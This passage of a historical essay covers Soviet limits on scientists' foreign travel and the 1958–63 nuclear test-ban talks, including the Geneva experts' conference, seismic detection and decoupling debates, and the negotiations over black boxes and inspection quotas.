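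The authorities also used informers. According to the Centropa interview, one of them, an interpreter, reported on the scientist, who then could not travel for six or seven years. He could talk to his American colleagues only when they came to him.

### Sending somebody else

Foreign hosts who invited a Soviet scientist by name could get a different one. In February 1957, Lev Landau, a leading theoretical physicist, and his co-author Evgeny Lifshitz agreed that somebody else would probably go to a conference in England in their place. Landau wrote to the English scientists that he doubted many of the people they had named would be able to attend, and that he hoped they would approach the Academy directly.

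A record of the conversation survives in a 16-page report on Landau, drawn from informers and hidden microphones, that the KGB's chairman sent to the head of the Central Committee's science department in December 1957. The Bukovsky Archive's *Landau on Hungary and Bolshevik Fascism* (2017) prints the report in an unverified English translation. According to the report, Landau had also tried to bypass the Academy that May, when Victor Weisskopf, who had led the American scientists' committee on visas in 1952, came to Moscow for a physics conference. Landau gave him an unauthorised list of Soviet scientists to invite to America, including himself, Lifshitz, Igor Tamm and Vitaly Ginzburg. The KGB complained that this had encouraged the Americans to try to impose their own choice of delegates on the Academy.

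The KGB had some reason to worry. It said the men on the list were directly involved in highly classified work, and that Landau had told Weisskopf that Tamm had done calculations for the atomic and hydrogen bombs. An American security officer would have objected to a similar conversation. The KGB also worried that Landau might not come back. Someone close to him had said it would be unwise to let him go, because he was not much attached to his wife and son.

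Some Soviet scientists defected, including a physicist who left in 1966 and found a post at the University of Toronto. In January 1971 the Soviet ministry of higher education cancelled its exchange with Toronto because the university kept him on. *Soviet-American Academic Exchanges, 1958-1975* also reports that when American universities sent personal invitations to senior scholars with posts at both Academy institutes and Soviet universities, the ministry usually declined for the scholars without telling them. It preferred to choose the lecturers itself and did not understand why an American university should insist on deciding who spoke on its campus.

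In response, department chairmen at the University of Maryland withdrew from an official exchange programme but made an exception for Soviet scientists whom their colleagues had invited, JTA's *Maryland Scientists Refuse Cooperation with Soviet Colleagues* reported. They cited the case of Benjamin Levich, a corresponding member of the Soviet Academy who had applied to emigrate to Israel. Maryland's physicists had invited him in September 1974 to teach for several months, but the Soviet government would not let him go.

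Nobody has counted the substitutions. Tikhonov notes that there are still no full statistics even on the party's formal decisions about scientific travel, and many substitutions would not appear in those decisions anyway, because an institute that expected a refusal could put forward someone else.

### Pyotr Kapitsa

The physicist Pyotr Kapitsa was the best-known scientist whom the Soviet state kept at home. He had worked at Cambridge since 1921, and in 1933 the university opened a laboratory built for his research. In August 1934 he visited the Soviet Union, and the authorities refused to let him leave. According to *Moscow Winter 1934*, he told his friend Gardiner that officials had said he was an important scientist and the country needed him. The secret police watched him that autumn, and Fradkin (2025) published their reports in *The Return of P. L. Kapitsa to the USSR*.

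Kapitsa's confinement was comfortable by Soviet standards. He received his Cambridge equipment in Moscow, where he ran a new institute. He lost the institute after the war, when he refused to work on the atomic bomb under Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police, and got it back after Stalin's death.

Kapitsa still could not travel to the West. In memoirs excerpted in Time's *Troubles with Intellectuals*, Khrushchev explained that the Soviet Union had few atomic weapons and wanted to hide how few, and that Kapitsa, who had many Western friends, might "drop a few words here, a few words there". Khrushchev said another possible reason was that "Stalin was still belching inside me".

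Secrecy alone does not explain the refusal, because in 1956 Khrushchev let Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet bomb programme, go to England. Kurchatov must have known far more about the stockpile than Kapitsa did. Pavel Rubinin, Kapitsa's assistant, thought the reason was Kapitsa's independence, such as his opposition to Trofim Lysenko, the agronomist whose attack on genetics had official support. In the Russian Peace and Democracy interview *Pavel Rubinin (Peter Kapitza's assistant), 1992*, Rubinin recalled that Kapitsa could visit Bulgaria, Poland, Romania and Czechoslovakia, but not Yugoslavia, which was communist but outside the Soviet bloc.

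Kapitsa's first trip to the West in almost 31 years was to Denmark in May 1965, to receive a medal named after Niels Bohr. *Soviet Nobel-winner has never toed the line*, on Papers Past, reports that he returned to England in 1966 and went to the United States in 1969. By then the Partial Test Ban Treaty was several years old. Nobody can say what he would have contributed to the treaty negotiations, but he was a rare Soviet physicist who had close friends in British science and the courage to argue with his own leaders.

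### The agreements of 1958 and 1959

The two governments began regular scientific visits in January 1958 under the Lacy–Zarubin agreement, named after its American and Soviet negotiators. The Soviet side asked for the clause on exchanges between the science academies. It also wanted technical visits more than the American side did, and the Americans often withheld them to obtain the cultural exchanges they preferred. The Russian International Affairs Council notes that the agreement set the length of scientific trips, from two weeks to a year, the size of some delegations, and even the Soviet cities that visitors could see.

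The academies signed their own agreement on 9 July 1959, and the National Research Council reprints the text. It set these quotas for 1959 and 1960:

| Type of visit | Soviet scientists | American scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Lectures and seminars by prominent scientists | about 20 | about 20 |
| One-month visits to study current research | 18 | 17 |
| Research stays of five or six months | 6 | 6 |

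For the study visits and research stays, the agreement listed fields and months, and the sending academy supplied the names. An American laboratory could expect one Soviet radio astronomer for a month but could not insist on a particular one. The receiving academy could reject a nominee but not choose a replacement, so under the quotas Moscow did not need to substitute anyone openly. Neither list of fields included seismology or any weapons-related subject.

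These 44 or so Soviet visitors were a tiny part of the traffic. The Soviet Academy sent roughly 1,600 people abroad in 1959 and received about as many foreign scientists. In 1970 it sent about 4,200 and received 7,500. Orlov puts the 1960 figure at over 6,000 travellers, but he includes the academies of the Soviet republics.

The best figures on refusals come from the separate exchange of young scholars between universities. From 1958 to 1969 the Soviet government refused 55 of 390 American nominees, or 14 percent, mostly because they wanted to study politically sensitive subjects such as modern history. The State Department refused 47 of 457 Soviet nominees, or 10 percent, mainly over technology, and American universities could not place another 39. The two governments' refusal rates are fairly similar, but they leave out the Soviet candidates whom their own government had rejected before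 nomination.

### What supervision did to talks on weapons

Soviet officials chose travellers at least as much for their loyalty as for not knowing secrets. Trusted men like Kurchatov could expect officials to listen to them when they returned, but the selection also excluded most people who knew about weapons and were willing to disagree. Landau told friends that he wanted no more classified work, and the KGB thought he was withdrawing from it partly to improve his chances of travelling. A scientist who gained permission to travel this way would have had less and less to tell anyone about weapons.

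The duty to report meant that foreign arguments could reach the leadership, as when Alexander Topchiev summarised Leo Szilárd's paper for the Central Committee. Mikhail Millionshchikov, the Soviet co-chair of the Doty–Millionshchikov group, wrote in a draft memorandum for the Academy in September 1972 that Pugwash brought together people who knew the problems well and could unofficially inform the government bodies that dealt with them (quoted in Evangelista, *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, 2023). He also credited Pugwash proposals with helping to produce six treaties. This claim is weak evidence because he was defending an organisation he helped to run, but he was well placed to know whether its members briefed officials.

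Soviet leaders could not have read reports from 4,200 trips a year, even if every scientist had written one. They therefore depended for information from abroad on a few senior people, who had the most to lose by bringing back unwelcome news.

Soviet scientists at every level took a risk when they spoke candidly, though Kapitsa risked less than most. According to Physics Today's *Pyotr Kapitza octogenarian dissident*, four of the five Soviet academicians at one Pugwash conference signed a condemnation of Sakharov, and Kapitsa refused. A younger delegate who refused might never have travelled abroad again.

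Soviet scientists needed no exit permission to meet Americans in Moscow, so Americans who wanted a franker opinion could go there. In 1957 Weisskopf heard more from Landau in Moscow than he would have heard from whoever the Academy sent abroad in Landau's place. By December the Central Committee had the details of their conversation on file.

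## The 1958 Conference of Experts on detecting nuclear tests

In July and August 1958, scientists from the two blocs spent seven weeks in Geneva working out how to monitor a ban on nuclear tests. According to *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, Jacobson and Stein's (1966) history of the test-ban talks, governments had never before given a group of scientists a negotiating task of its own. Travel limits hardly affected this official meeting, but secrecy, instructions from the scientists' governments and a shortage of data mattered a great deal.

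### An offer that Dulles expected Moscow to refuse

On 31 March 1958, nine days after finishing a rapid series of tests, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing and called on the other nuclear powers to do the same. The United States was about to begin a long series of its own. Eisenhower dismissed the announcement as a "gimmick", but it was popular around the world and he needed a reply. On 8 April he wrote to Khrushchev, repeating an older American suggestion that experts from both sides should first study how to check compliance. John Foster Dulles, the Secretary of State, apparently drafted the letter himself and thought it extremely unlikely that Moscow would accept. Khrushchev refused, but Eisenhower asked again on 28 April, and Khrushchev agreed on 9 May.

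Most officials in Washington were surprised, and nobody had planned for it. The State Department had sent the second letter without consulting the Defense Department or the Atomic Energy Commission, both of which opposed a test ban on its own. Hans Bethe, a Cornell physicist, had reported to the National Security Council in early April on a secret study of a ban. Jacobson and Stein found that the council spent about 40 minutes on how a ban would affect the military balance and about five on whether anyone could detect violations. The administration never decided how small an explosion a monitoring network had to detect.

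### The two delegations

James Fisk, a vice-president of Bell Telephone Laboratories, led a single Western team of Americans, Britons, a Frenchman and a Canadian. The White House tried to balance the American members' views on a test ban. Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, wanted Edward Teller, the best-known scientific opponent of a ban. He met so much resistance that he instead proposed Ernest Lawrence, the head of Teller's laboratory at Livermore. Robert Bacher of the California Institute of Technology mildly favoured a ban, and Fisk was considered neutral.

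Yevgeny Fedorov, a geophysicist and Communist Party member, led the Soviet delegation. It included the Nobel laureate Nikolai Semenov, the seismologist Mikhail Sadovsky and Igor Tamm, whose name Landau had given to Weisskopf a year earlier. Tamm was the only Soviet delegate outside the party, and he had a small role. Semyon Tsarapkin, a senior diplomat, was a full member. He never spoke in the formal sessions, but the other participants could see that he did much to decide the Eastern position. The Americans brought three State Department officials as advisers, the oldest of them 43. Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania also sent delegations. Scoville, one of the American advisers, thought the Soviet scientists had written those delegations' papers, according to *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, his account for the CIA.

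Dulles met Fisk, Lawrence and Bacher in early June. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records him describing their mission as "purely technical". Washington would decide later whether a particular monitoring system was good enough. A few days later, he told reporters that he did not expect the scientists to need political guidance. But he did give them one political instruction, to design a network that could cover mainland China without mentioning China, because the United States did not recognise its government.

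The Soviet delegation, led by Fedorov, spent the first two days trying to make the West agree in advance that a successful conference would end testing. Fisk's team refused. The Soviets then asked for a day's delay, which Scoville assumed they needed to get instructions, and dropped the demand.

### What the experts agreed

They recommended four methods of detection:

| Method | What it could detect | Main weakness |
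|---|---|---|
| Sound waves | One-kiloton explosions in the air up to at least 30 km high; small explosions in the oceans from 10,000 km away | Meteors and volcanoes can produce similar signals |
| Radioactive debris | One-kiloton explosions up to 10 km high, after 5 to 20 days from the ground or 2 to 5 days by aircraft | Debris from a deep underground explosion stays underground |
| The radio pulse from an explosion | Explosions on or above the ground, at long range | Beyond 1,000 km it is hard to tell from lightning |
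| Seismic waves | Underground explosions | Small earthquakes look similar |

The Soviet scientists usually argued from theory and made detection sound easy, while the Americans argued from measurements and stressed the difficulties. Semenov amused the Western side by saying that some experimental evidence must be wrong because it conflicted with his theories. But the Soviet scientists could be persuaded. When they proposed very long ranges for detecting sound waves, three Western scientists spent the night analyzing more than 200 observations of real tests and proposed much shorter ranges, which the Soviet side accepted almost unchanged.

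Aircraft were harder to agree on, because a plane that collects debris can also take photographs. The Soviet delegation resisted for weeks before accepting occasional sampling flights over its territory, in Soviet aircraft with foreign observers on board.

Both sides withheld what they knew about their own detection systems. Late in the conference Fedorov tried to strengthen an argument by announcing that Soviet instruments had detected 32 explosions in that summer's American tests in the Pacific, and he gave the time of each. The Atomic Energy Commission had announced only 14. The Americans had planned 32, but two had failed to go off, so the Western scientists concluded that the Soviet list came from a source other than instruments. Jacobson and Stein suggest that Soviet ships had been listening to American communications.

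### Why five kilotons

The number of control posts depended mainly on how small an underground explosion the network had to identify. The American method relied on the direction in which the ground first moves. After an explosion, the ground should first move away from the source at every station, but after an earthquake it usually moves toward the source at some stations. One clear movement toward the source rules out an explosion, but the first movement is faint and easily lost in the noise. The Western scientists wanted five posts to record it clearly, so identifying weaker explosions required posts closer together.

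Fedorov proposed 100 to 110 posts. The Western side estimated that this network would identify 90 percent of underground explosions at 20 kilotons, 50 percent at 5 kilotons and 5 percent at 1 kiloton. The American physicists Harold Brown and Richard Latter calculated that identifying 90 percent at 1 kiloton would take about 650 posts, far more than Moscow would allow. On 5 August William Penney, a British member of the Western team, proposed a compromise of about 170 posts, which would work well at 5 kilotons and poorly at 1 kiloton.

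Fisk tried hard to find out whether Washington could accept the risk in Penney's plan, but got no answer. He also suggested that the experts describe all three networks and let governments choose, but Fedorov would agree only to a report describing one. On 11 August the two sides settled on a network much like Penney's. Dulles had told Fisk's delegation to leave political judgements to Washington, but Washington would not make the main one, so the scientists made it themselves.

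The final plan had 160 to 170 posts on land and about ten on ships, each with some 30 specialists. Scoville expected 15 to 20 of the posts to be in the Soviet Union. For earthquakes with signals equivalent to a 5-kiloton explosion, the network would recognise about 90 percent as earthquakes. That left 20 to 100 events a year worldwide that might be explosions of 5 kilotons or more, and the control organisation could send inspectors there. The experts did not settle who would staff the posts or who would order an inspection, and diplomats spent years on both questions.

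### One explosion in Nevada

The experts based all their estimates for underground explosions on a single nuclear test, Rainier, a 1.7-kiloton shot that the United States fired inside a mountain in Nevada in September 1957. The Soviet scientists added data from large chemical explosions, but the experts used Rainier to calculate how well the network would perform.

The Rainier test was a poor basis for judging how well underground tests could be detected. The Americans had not designed it as a test of detection, and the seismological stations that tried to record it were volunteers. A station in Alaska, 2,350 miles away, picked up a signal, but its staff might have missed it without advance notice of the test. Investigators who knew exactly where the bomb had gone off still took more than two months to find any radioactive material, which suggested that inspectors searching a suspicious area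 in Siberia would have difficulty.

American specialists knew how thin the evidence was. In June 1958 a Senate subcommittee published answers from 35 seismologists, geophysicists and geologists. Some said underground explosions were detectable, some said only certain ones were, and others said nobody could generalise yet. Bethe's panel had no seismologist.

### How Hardtack II changed the numbers

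The United States conducted another series of tests in Nevada, Hardtack II, from September to the end of October 1958, just before a moratorium began. Two of its underground explosions, Logan at 5 kilotons and Blanca at about 20, produced good seismic records, from which American seismologists drew two conclusions.

The original estimate of the size of Rainier's signal was too high. Seven of the stations that recorded the signal gave unusually high readings, and the average left out three stations at similar distances that recorded nothing. The seismologists lowered Rainier's magnitude from 4.25 to 4.06. Weaker earthquakes are more common, so the revision increased the number of earthquakes that could be confused with an explosion of any given size.

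First motion was also harder to read than the experts had thought. They had assumed that it needed to be twice as strong as the background noise, but the seismologists now put the figure at three times. If noise hides the first push, an analyst may see only the pull that follows and mistake a bomb for an earthquake.

A panel under Lloyd Berkner, a science administrator, worked out what this meant for the Geneva network in early 1959. Its figures are for unidentified earthquakes on all continents in a year:

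| Signal equivalent to an explosion of at least | Experts' estimate, August 1958 | Same network after Hardtack II | Same posts, better equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 kilotons | 20–100 | 1,500 | 300 |
| 10 kilotons | not given | 400 | 40 |
| 20 kilotons | not given | 60 | 15 |

If inspectors had visited every unidentified event at the five-kiloton threshold, they would have made at most two visits a week under the original estimate (100 ÷ 52) and about four a day under the revised one (1,500 ÷ 365). To bring the number of events back to between 20 and 100, the governments would have had to raise the threshold to 20 kilotons, more than the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Better equipment, mainly 100 seismometers at each post instead of 10, would have lowered that threshold to about 10 kilotons.

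Most of the increase in unidentified events probably came from the trouble with first motion. According to Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, the American count of earthquakes as strong as a one-kiloton explosion, identified or not, rose from 10,000 per year before Hardtack II to 25,000 per year after it. That count grew by a factor of 2.5, while the number of unidentified events at 5 kilotons rose at least fifteenfold.

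The American scientists who first saw the new data thought the changes were within experimental error. By January 1959 the president's science advisers took them much more seriously. Eisenhower, who is said to have been furious, decided that his negotiators had to tell the Soviet side. Tsarapkin, by then the chief Soviet negotiator, accused the West of trying to wreck the talks and for ten months refused to let scientists examine the figures.

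### Decoupling

Edward Teller thought that no monitoring system could stop a determined cheat. After the conference, he asked scientists at Livermore and the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, to look for ways to hide a test. Their early ideas included setting off a bomb inside a container that expanded like a lung. Albert Latter of RAND came up with a more practical method, which was to set off the bomb in a large underground hole.

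A bomb exploded in tightly packed rock crushes the rock and pushes it outward permanently, which makes a strong seismic wave. If the bomb explodes in the middle of a large enough cavity, the blast spreads out before it reaches the walls. The pressure there is low enough that the rock flexes and springs back, and much less energy leaves as seismic waves. Such an explosion is described as "decoupled" from the ground.

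The outline that Fisk gave Dulles before the conference already included the question of whether a 50-kiloton underground test could be made to look like one of 10 kilotons or even 1. At Geneva Bethe presented a calculation meant to prove that exploding a bomb in a cavity would not help hide it, but he later had to admit that the calculation was wrong. In early 1959 Latter estimated that a cavity could weaken the signal by a factor of 300, while Bethe thought the factor was 700.

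In December 1966, American scientists measured the effect by setting off a 0.38-kiloton nuclear device in Mississippi, in a cavity that an earlier nuclear test had left in a salt dome. They found a reduction by a factor of about 70. This was far below the 1959 estimates, but it would still have been a serious problem for the Geneva network, because it would make a 350-kiloton explosion look like one of 5 kilotons.

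The difficulty was digging the cavity, which made hiding a test of a few kilotons much more plausible than hiding one of a few hundred. For a 10-kiloton bomb, Latter's theory required a spherical cavity 360 feet across and 3,000 feet underground. The volume has to grow in proportion to the yield, so a 350-kiloton bomb at the same depth would need a cavity nearly 1,200 feet across, and the builders would have to get rid of the rock without anyone noticing.

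The American government kept the decoupling theory secret until December 1959, partly to avoid teaching the Soviet Union how to cheat. The Berkner panel's findings, released in June 1959, mentioned only a reduction of "ten or more", which Jacobson and Stein call grossly misleading. Opponents of a ban had to base their public case on the Hardtack II data, although decoupling worried them more, and supporters could not answer an argument they had not heard. In this case secrecy harmed a treaty debate that involved only Americans.

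### The technical talks of 1959

A first technical working group, on explosions at high altitude and in space, met that summer and produced a report. Tsarapkin gave way on the seismic data in November, and a second group, again led by Fisk and Fedorov, met in Geneva from 25 November until shortly before Christmas. The American scientists wanted to re-estimate what the 1958 network could do. Fedorov treated the 1958 report as a settled agreement, and his behavior suggested he had orders not to accept anything that made detection look harder.

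The Soviet side said that the American seismographs did not match the ones the experts had specified, so the new records were irrelevant. In the second week the delegates discovered that the Russian and English versions of the 1958 report could be read as describing different instruments. The only American scientist at the conference fluent in Russian had left before the final texts were ready. The Americans quickly built a seismograph to the Soviet reading and installed it in Oklahoma beside one of their own. A small earthquake occurred within eight hours, and the Soviet version was clearly worse at showing first motion. The Soviet scientists did not change their position.

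They also disagreed about how to read the same data. Yuri Riznichenko, a Soviet seismologist, left out some low readings, including all those from stations between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres away, where he considered measurements unreliable. John Tukey, an American statistician, said that his profession would find this very peculiar. The two sides ended up with different formulas for the magnitude M of an explosion of Y kilotons:

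- American: M = 3.65 + log Y
- Soviet: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

For 1 kiloton, log Y is zero, so the magnitudes are 3.65 and 4.2. Earthquakes become roughly ten times as common with each one-unit drop in magnitude, so a gap of 0.55 means about three and a half times as many earthquakes to check. The Americans counted 25,000 a year and the Soviet scientists first said 7,400, which is close to that ratio. Their final report lowered the Soviet figure to 3,000.

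Bethe and Latter presented the decoupling theory. Bethe supported a test ban and later said he was "deeply embarrassed" because the theory implied that the Russians might cheat on a massive scale. One Soviet scientist replied that a cavity would make almost no difference to the signal, and another that it might even strengthen it. According to Jacobson and Stein, the Soviet scientists eventually accepted the theory on paper but denied that anyone had shown it would work. Fedorov pointed out that Latter had written a book with Teller against a test ban, and asked Fisk whether he had come to help end testing or to prevent it.

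The group agreed on some improvements to equipment and left everything important to the diplomats. Barth found that each scientist's position matched his nationality, even though the Americans disagreed among themselves about a test ban. He saw no evidence in the transcripts that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments. The data were uncertain enough that honest people could interpret them either way, and every scientist there knew which interpretation suited his government.

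The American scientists asked early on for smaller, informal meetings, which they thought would help. Fedorov's team agreed only in the last week. Some differences narrowed then, which is modest evidence that contact with less supervision would have achieved more.

### Did the conference help?

The best argument for the conference's value is that negotiations followed it almost at once. On 22 August, the day after it closed, Eisenhower offered to negotiate a treaty on the basis of the experts' report, and said the report mattered all the more because Soviet experts had agreed to it. Talks opened on 31 October. The Soviet draft for a control organisation, reproduced in the State Department's *Telegram Supnu 121 From Geneva*, also started from the experts' methods. The State Department already wanted talks for the sake of world opinion, so talks might have begun anyway. But the Defense Department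 and the Atomic Energy Commission opposed them, and overruling both would have been harder without the experts' finding that monitoring was feasible.

The conference also changed some minds about Soviet intentions. Scoville wrote that many American delegates had arrived believing that Moscow wanted a ban it could secretly break, and that every Western delegate he asked had dropped this view by the end. The Soviet side had pressed for a network sensitive to one kiloton, which a government planning to cheat would be unlikely to want. Scoville predicted that the Soviet Union would openly abandon a moratorium rather than risk being caught breaking it, and in 1961 it openly resumed testing.

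The experts gave governments precise numbers based on one explosion. For three years, 170 to 180 posts remained the starting point for negotiators, and Soviet diplomats treated each correction as a breach of faith. A report that described three possible networks, as Fisk had suggested, would have been easier to revise.

Earlier contact probably would not have exposed the weakness of the data on explosions any sooner. The Americans already knew that Rainier was their only case, and Fedorov said in 1959 that the Soviet Union had never tested a nuclear device underground. Better data required more underground explosions, which a conference could not supply.

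Earlier contact might have helped much more with earthquakes. The Americans had extrapolated their estimates of the number of Soviet earthquakes from records of 1932 and 1936. Wolfgang Panofsky, a physicist in the American delegation of 1959, told Congress in 1960 that good counts of small earthquakes existed only for California and New Zealand, and that the resulting uncertainty was larger than the whole change Hardtack II had made to the count. In 1962, with more and newer records, the Americans cut their estimate of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4 from about 600 a year to 170. Burr and Montford therefore call the American warning of 1959 mistaken. Soviet seismologists had been closer to the truth about the number of earthquakes, even if their statistics were dubious.

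The Berkner panel thought Soviet seismology was ahead of American work in many respects, yet the academies' 1959 exchange agreement did not list the subject. A few seismologists from each side could have spent some months in the other's institutes, comparing earthquake catalogues and magnitude scales without revealing military secrets. It is unclear whether Moscow would have released the records, but this is one of the clearer cases in which ordinary scientific contact might have removed an obstacle to a treaty.

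Dulles suggested in late October 1958 that the talks had done harm. Time reported him saying that, according to some Western experts, the summer's discussions had "opened the eyes of the Soviet Union" to how far behind it was in knowledge of nuclear weapons, and that it had therefore lost interest in a ban. He seems to have worried in private too. In the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1958) of 28 October, he remarks that the Soviets appeared to be taking a new look at their position.

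The timing gives the idea some support, since the Soviet Union had resumed testing that autumn and said it would continue until it had roughly matched the year's American and British tests. But Dulles gave no evidence, and the experts had discussed detecting bombs, not designing them. The Americans had also rushed through tests before the moratorium. The Soviet government probably had not lost interest in a ban, since it stopped testing in November and did not start again for almost three years, and in April 1959 Khrushchev accepted the idea of a yearly quota of inspections.

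## Informal channels and the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963

Once Khrushchev had accepted a yearly quota of inspections, the two governments had to agree on a number. In July 1960 Soviet negotiators offered three a year on Soviet territory. The usual American figure was 20, which Burr and Montford trace to the idea of checking a fifth of the seismic events in the Soviet Union that instruments could not identify.

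Official talks between scientists had just broken down. In May 1960 seismologists from both sides met almost daily in Geneva to plan joint research. Mikhail Sadovsky, who had been at the 1958 conference, conceded that identifying five-kiloton explosions was still a task for the future. Jacobson and Stein call this perhaps the most candid public admission of the difficulty by any Soviet representative. But the Paris summit had collapsed that month over the U-2 spy plane, and Soviet diplomats soon announced that their country would not set off any explosions for research. The seismologists disbanded without a joint report. In November 1961 the Soviet Union also withdrew its offer of three inspections, saying that each country's own instruments were enough.

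### A station without a staff

Scientists found a possible way round the problem at the tenth Pugwash conference, held in London from 3 to 7 September 1962. Three Americans, none of them a seismologist, and three Soviet participants signed a statement proposing sealed, automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes". The Soviet signers were the physicists Igor Tamm and Lev Artsimovich and the seismologist Yuri Riznichenko, who had quarrelled with Americans over data in 1959.

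A black box would hold seismometers and a recorder, and would log ground motion unattended. Western governments had just given up their demand for foreign staff at control posts, so Soviet citizens would run the posts on Soviet soil. They could alter an awkward record or falsely report a breakdown. A sealed instrument would give the West some data that did not depend on the operators' honesty.

A broken seal would be one sign of tampering. Llewellyn Thompson, until recently the American ambassador in Moscow, suggested another to Kennedy that September. If the stations radioed their readings, he said, the other side would know at once when one stopped working (*Meeting on the Soviet Union on 29 September 1962*, transcribed by Naftali and Zelikow). Other stations would provide a further check. A large earthquake in Japan, for example, would reach each box at a predictable time, so a record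 without it would look suspicious. Kennedy later asked that foreign observers also visit periodically to set up portable seismometers beside the sealed ones.

The boxes could reduce the need for inspections by identifying more earthquakes. Suppose that distant instruments leave 100 Soviet events a year unexplained, the number implied by the American quota of 20 inspections if inspectors check one event in five. If nearby boxes show that half of these events are earthquakes, inspectors can check a fifth of the rest with ten visits. For three visits to be enough, the boxes would have to leave only 15 events unexplained. The six scientists did not say how many events would remain unexplained. They concluded that an international commission would "need to request very few on-site inspections", which implied that it would need some. In private, some of the Americans at the conference said they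 thought the West would be satisfied with very few.

### From Pugwash to the Kremlin

Khrushchev (1962) put the idea to Kennedy on 28 September, three weeks after the conference. In *Khrushchev to Kennedy*, he called it "a sort of mechanical control without men". He thought existing instruments were adequate, but to remove American doubts he would accept automatic stations near the borders of the nuclear powers and two or three inside each country, in its earthquake zones. He had heard that very prominent American scientists approved. "So it appears that the scientists are already in agreement," he wrote, concluding that the governments could move quickly. He offered no inspections.

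Kennedy discussed the letter the next day with Thompson and Charles Bohlen, another former ambassador to Moscow. Bohlen objected that no reading from a box could distinguish certain natural events from a nuclear explosion. Jerome Wiesner, by then the president's science adviser, joined them later. According to Naftali and Zelikow, Kennedy asked him how to answer some of the Soviet arguments but did not tell him they came from a letter by Khrushchev.

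Kennedy replied on 8 October. In *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*, he called the Pugwash suggestions interesting but said that his scientists wanted many more than two or three stations. He also wanted "a modest number of on-site inspections" but did not say how many.

The Cuban missile crisis then took up the rest of the month. In the messages that ended it on 28 October, both leaders said they wanted to return to disarmament, and Kennedy named a test ban as a priority, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. In December Soviet diplomats proposed three sites for black boxes and agreed that foreigners could help deliver and replace them. On 19 December Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy again and offered two or three inspections a year, with precautions against spying such as Soviet aircraft with screened windows and a ban on cameras. Kennedy was "exhilarated",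 according to the historian Arthur Schlesinger, who worked for him.

But Khrushchev also wrote in his letter that Arthur Dean, the chief American test-ban negotiator, had told a Soviet diplomat that two to four inspections would be enough. In *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, Kennedy (1963) replied on 28 December that the only number Dean had mentioned was eight to ten.

Kennedy also corrected Khrushchev's description of the black boxes as a British idea, replying that his own officials had reported it to him as a Soviet one. Jacobson and Stein (1966) list this among the apparent errors that American officials attributed to hasty drafting in Moscow. The secret letters from that autumn make haste seem a less likely explanation, because Khrushchev had credited the British scientists Edward Bullard and William Penney in September, and Kennedy had credited the same two men in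 October. Neither government seems to have known clearly who had said what in London.

Kennedy also pointed out that the American signers had spoken only for themselves. Khrushchev may have found that hard to believe, since his own scientists went to such conferences with instructions. He later told the British ambassador that the Western scientists who favoured inspection were "only scientists employed by US and British government" (quoted in Burr and Montford).

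### What Dean and Wiesner had said

Dean met Vasily Kuznetsov, a Soviet deputy foreign minister, on 30 October and again on 7 November. Khrushchev's figure of two to four inspections referred to the first meeting. Jacobson and Stein, who interviewed Dean, report that he mentioned "a small number" of inspections that day. Dean maintained that he told Kuznetsov at both meetings that two or three would not be enough. On 7 November he said that the United States might accept eight to ten inspections, together with eight to ten control posts run by Soviet staff.

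The American account of Dean's conversations is more convincing. His instructions did not allow him to propose fewer than eight inspections, and even if Kuznetsov misheard him in October, their second meeting came six weeks before Khrushchev made his offer. The Soviet delegates still repeated their version in Geneva in 1963.

The Wiesner conversation is harder to explain away. In late October, Wiesner wanted to get the negotiations moving and talked privately in Washington with Yevgeny Fedorov, who had led the Soviet delegation in 1958 and whom he knew through Pugwash. In Jacobson and Stein's account, he told Fedorov he was confident that the United States would lower its demand if the Soviet Union returned to its earlier position of accepting a small number of inspections. The lowest American figure until then had been 12.

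The earlier Soviet position was a quota of three inspections. Wiesner meant that offering three again would restart the bargaining, but Fedorov could easily have understood him to mean that it would end it. Soviet delegates later said that Wiesner had asked for a quota of two or three and had promised that it would open the way to a treaty.

American delegates replied that "no official representative" of their government had ever called two or three inspections acceptable, but never denied the Soviet account of this conversation. That hurt them with the eight non-aligned countries at the Geneva talks, because Wiesner had explained the American technical case to those countries. Some American officials conceded that Moscow might have "honestly misunderstood".

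Private talks between diplomats and politicians could go wrong in the same way. On 18 September the president's brother, Robert Kennedy, had met the Soviet ambassador to discuss a pause in underground tests. The president believed his brother had mentioned a pause of six months. Ten days later Khrushchev wrote to welcome what he took to be American agreement in principle, and proposed a pause of five years.

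Khrushchev told Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor who visited him in 1963, that he had used the reports of Dean's and Wiesner's remarks to persuade the Council of Ministers to offer three inspections again. When the Americans asked for more, he said, he felt betrayed, and with critics at home and in China he could not ask his colleagues for another concession. Khrushchev had an obvious interest in blaming Washington, but his account fits his government's refusal to go above three inspections in 1963.

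The misunderstanding therefore probably did some harm, but it may also have led to the offer. Moscow had rejected all inspections for a year, and if Fedorov had reported that the Americans would insist on at least eight, Khrushchev might have offered none.

### Three or seven

| Date | American demand per year | Soviet offer per year |
|---|---|---|
| July 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| From November 1961 | 12–20 | none |
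| November 1962 | 8–10 | none |
| December 1962 | 8–10 | 2–3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2–3 |

Negotiators met in Washington and New York in January 1963 to close the gap. The British joined at Prime Minister Harold Macmillan's request, according to the Office of the Historian's *January 1963*. The talks made some progress on black boxes. In an oral history published by ADST, an association that records diplomats' memories, the American official James Goodby recalled taking a National Geographic map to the Soviet mission and marking with crosses where he wanted the boxes. The Americans first asked for ten on Soviet territory and later said seven might do. The Soviet side stayed at three, though it agreed to move two of its sites after Kennedy complained that they lay outside the main earthquake zones. A box outside those zones would help detect events but would be less useful for showing which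 were earthquakes.

The two sides could not agree on which aspect of inspections to discuss first. The Americans wanted to start with how inspectors would work, including how large an area they could search and what equipment they could use. Goodby explained that if inspectors had real freedom, the administration could defend a lower number of inspections in the Senate, perhaps five. The Soviet side wanted to agree on the number first and regarded discussion of the other issues as delay. The Soviets ended the talks on 31 January.

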